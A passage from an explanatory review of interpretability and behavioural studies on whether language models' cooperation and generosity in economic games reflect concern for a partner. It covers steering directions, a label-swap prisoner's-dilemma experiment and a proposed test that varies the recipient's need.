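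Steering a model along a separate direction for forgiveness made it sound more forgiving but send less money in a trust game with a partner that had betrayed it. It often sent about $30, which it described as a careful way to rebuild confidence. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found a similar gap between what agents said and what they did in auctions. Instructing them to reason about the worst case raised the share of responses that did so from 2 to 43 per cent but hardly changed the average error in their bids. A tester who judged agents by their explanations would have overestimated the effect in both experiments.

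Sun and Zhang also found a partly separate direction for how generous the model expected others to be, which could help testers interpret the trust game. A tester could steer the model towards altruism and ask how much it expected its partner to return. If the model sent more and also expected more back, greater trust could explain some of the increase in the amount sent.

### Changing the names of the actions

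*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) studies what happens when a game's wording changes but its incentives stay the same. Four models, told to maximise their own payoffs, played a 50-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. When they had to answer with a single word, the three larger models cooperated in every round of every run, while Llama-3-8B almost always defected.

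The researchers then removed the game's name and description, and finally replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the first player cooperated.

| Version of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named, with the usual labels | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unnamed, with the usual labels | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
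| Unnamed, with Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The larger models' perfect cooperation depended on the labels. Llama-3-8B defected when given the game's name and description, but cooperated much more often without them.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 games with random payoffs and the labels Circle and Square. Six were social dilemmas, with the same conflict of interests as the prisoner's dilemma. In these six, the larger models cooperated between 0 and 39 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that no model locked into cooperation, although Llama-3-8B came close in one game, where it cooperated 95 per cent of the time.

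The same random dilemma shows that no fixed concern for the partner can explain the larger models' behaviour in both games. The named game has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so, as in the ten-round version described earlier, a player needs a w above 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperative partner purely out of concern. In the random dilemma, cooperating loses the first player only 1 point and brings its partner 2 or 5, depending on what the partner does, so a w above 1/2 is always enough. If concern explained the three larger models' cooperation in the named game, they should have cooperated in the random dilemma too, but they did so only 39, 7 and 0 per cent of the time.

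The larger models' cooperation also depended on their partner. When they played the named game with Llama-3-8B, both sides ended up defecting. Cooperating with a defector only requires a w above 1/4, so a player with a w above 2/3 would have kept cooperating. The prompt still contained the word "Cooperate", so the label alone was also not enough to sustain cooperation.

### Inside the smaller model

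Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens to see how the choice between Cooperate and Defect develops inside Llama-3-8B. This method applies the network's final output step to earlier layers to estimate which word the model would favour if it stopped there. Defect was the favoured word for roughly the first three quarters of the 32 layers. The estimated probability of Cooperate then rose to 0.95, but fell to 0.39 at the last layer. When the options were labelled Circle and Square, the late rise disappeared.

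The base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, showed an even stronger surge and no final correction. The tendency to favour Cooperate therefore seems to come from the original training on text rather than from later training to be helpful.

The researchers' results do not support their further proposal that the size of the final correction tracks which models defect. On prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3-70B ended with a probability of 0.82 for Cooperate, but it almost always defected when it reasoned before answering.

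They then clamped one direction at a single layer of Llama-3-8B. As they raised the value from −30 to 30, the probability of Cooperate rose steadily from 0 to 0.93, and the model's text stayed fluent. This is direct evidence that activity in that layer can control the choice, but there are three reasons to doubt that the direction represents cooperation.

- When the researchers extracted the direction again from new prompts, they got a nearly unrelated one that had much less effect when clamped.
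- Two of the three random directions also produced large swings. One took the probability of Cooperate from 0.86 at −30 to 0.04 at 30. Reversing a random direction gives an equally random one, so it doesn't matter that this swing ran the other way.
- In the Stag Hunt, the direction that favoured Cooperate pushed the model towards hunting hare, the safe option that leaves a partner hunting stag with nothing. A direction that represented the partner's welfare should have had the opposite effect.

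The original direction may still be special, because its effect was smooth over 20 settings, but the size of the swing alone does not show that it is.

### Why transfer and dependence on words can both hold

The Llama dictator-game results suggest a mechanism that works across games, while the label swap suggests a response to particular words. These findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues changed the rules but kept ordinary language about giving, sending and keeping money, while Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the words but kept the incentives. A model could have one mechanism that produces generous answers in many games but is active only when the wording suggests that generosity is relevant. Steering acts on the mechanism directly, so it could work in games where the wording alone would not activate it.

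The two teams also used different models and directions. Nobody appears to have tried a direction from the dictator game in a prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels. All the models date from 2024 and are much less capable than today's leading systems, which may depend less on familiar words.

Replacing "Cooperate" with a neutral label such as Circle or Square also removes information, because the model then has to work out from a table of payoffs which action helps its partner. A model that cared about its partner but misread the table would look indifferent. This is a real possibility, because the models often played the neutral games badly even by selfish standards. Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, in 42 per cent of the 48 games, and Llama-3-70B did so in none.

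The label swap is therefore good evidence that cooperation in the named game did not come from a stable concern for the partner, but weaker evidence that the models lack such concern. A tester could first ask the model which option gives its partner more, and include only the games where it reliably answers correctly.

### The recipient's welfare or a style of answering?

Subtracting a model's activity under a selfish persona from its activity under a generous one gives a direction that is unlikely to represent the recipient's welfare. In the dictator game, the recipient is the same in both prompts, an unnamed player about whom the model has no information. Any activity that tracked how much the recipient needed the money would tend to be the same under both personas and cancel out, unless the generous persona made the model attend more to the recipient. The subtraction mostly keeps what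 changes with the persona, including its vocabulary, its attitude to money and its preferred rule of division.

Personas change much more than one trait. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) found directions in three small models for three parts of a supportive reply: acknowledging feelings, showing understanding and inviting the person to say more. Describing the model as a particular kind of person greatly changed how empathic its replies were, but the three directions together accounted for only about 3 per cent of the resulting change in internal activity, by a measure based on squared distances. A direction found by subtracting one persona's activity from another's would pick up much of the rest.

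Giving can also change for reasons that have little to do with altruism. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that inducing sadness made reasoning models give more in the dictator game. Cadile saw a similar ambiguity in one of the empathy directions. Every response scored negative on it, and empathic responses were only less negative, so the direction may have measured an "absence of task focus". A model that puts less weight on its task may help more just because it gives up less by helping.

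A steered model and a model prompted to be generous might make the same gift through different internal processes. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), the most active features in a prompted agent were closer to those of an ordinary agent than to those of a steered one.

### A test in which need varies

To find out what an altruism direction represents, a tester could use a helping task without familiar labels and vary how much the recipient needs help. Suppose a language model has 100 units of computing time for a job and must choose between two options: Circle, which keeps all 100 units, and Square, which transfers 10 of them to another program. In half the trials, the other program will fail without the extra units. In the rest, it has already finished and cannot use them. The tester states these facts in the prompt without using words such as "help",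 "share" and "generous", and randomly switches which label goes with which option. Before the trials, the tester checks that the model understands what each option does.

The tester would then run the same trials with the direction strengthened and with it removed. Removing it matters more for understanding ordinary behaviour, because strengthening it can produce generosity the model would not otherwise show.

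| What the direction represents | Effect of strengthening it | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the recipient's welfare | More transfers when the program needs them, but not when it has finished | Fewer transfers when the program needs them |
| Readiness to give things away | More transfers whether or not the program needs them | Fewer transfers in both cases |
| A response to words such as "cooperate" | No consistent effect | Little or no effect |

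Random directions of the same length should not produce the first pattern. The tester should also repeat the trials with other resources and kinds of need, because a direction's effect can reverse in a different context. The first pattern would be equally consistent with a model that is following a role and one that is concerned for others.

A direction calculated from the recipient's need might be a better starting point. The tester would keep the persona the same and subtract the model's average activity when the recipient has plenty from its average activity when the recipient has too little. Strengthening this direction should make the model act as if the recipient needed more, and removing it should make the model treat needy and well-supplied recipients alike. The tester could then compare this direction with the one from the generous and selfish personas. If removing the need direction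 stopped the model from favoring needy recipients, but removing the persona direction did not, the persona direction would be better described as a style of answering.
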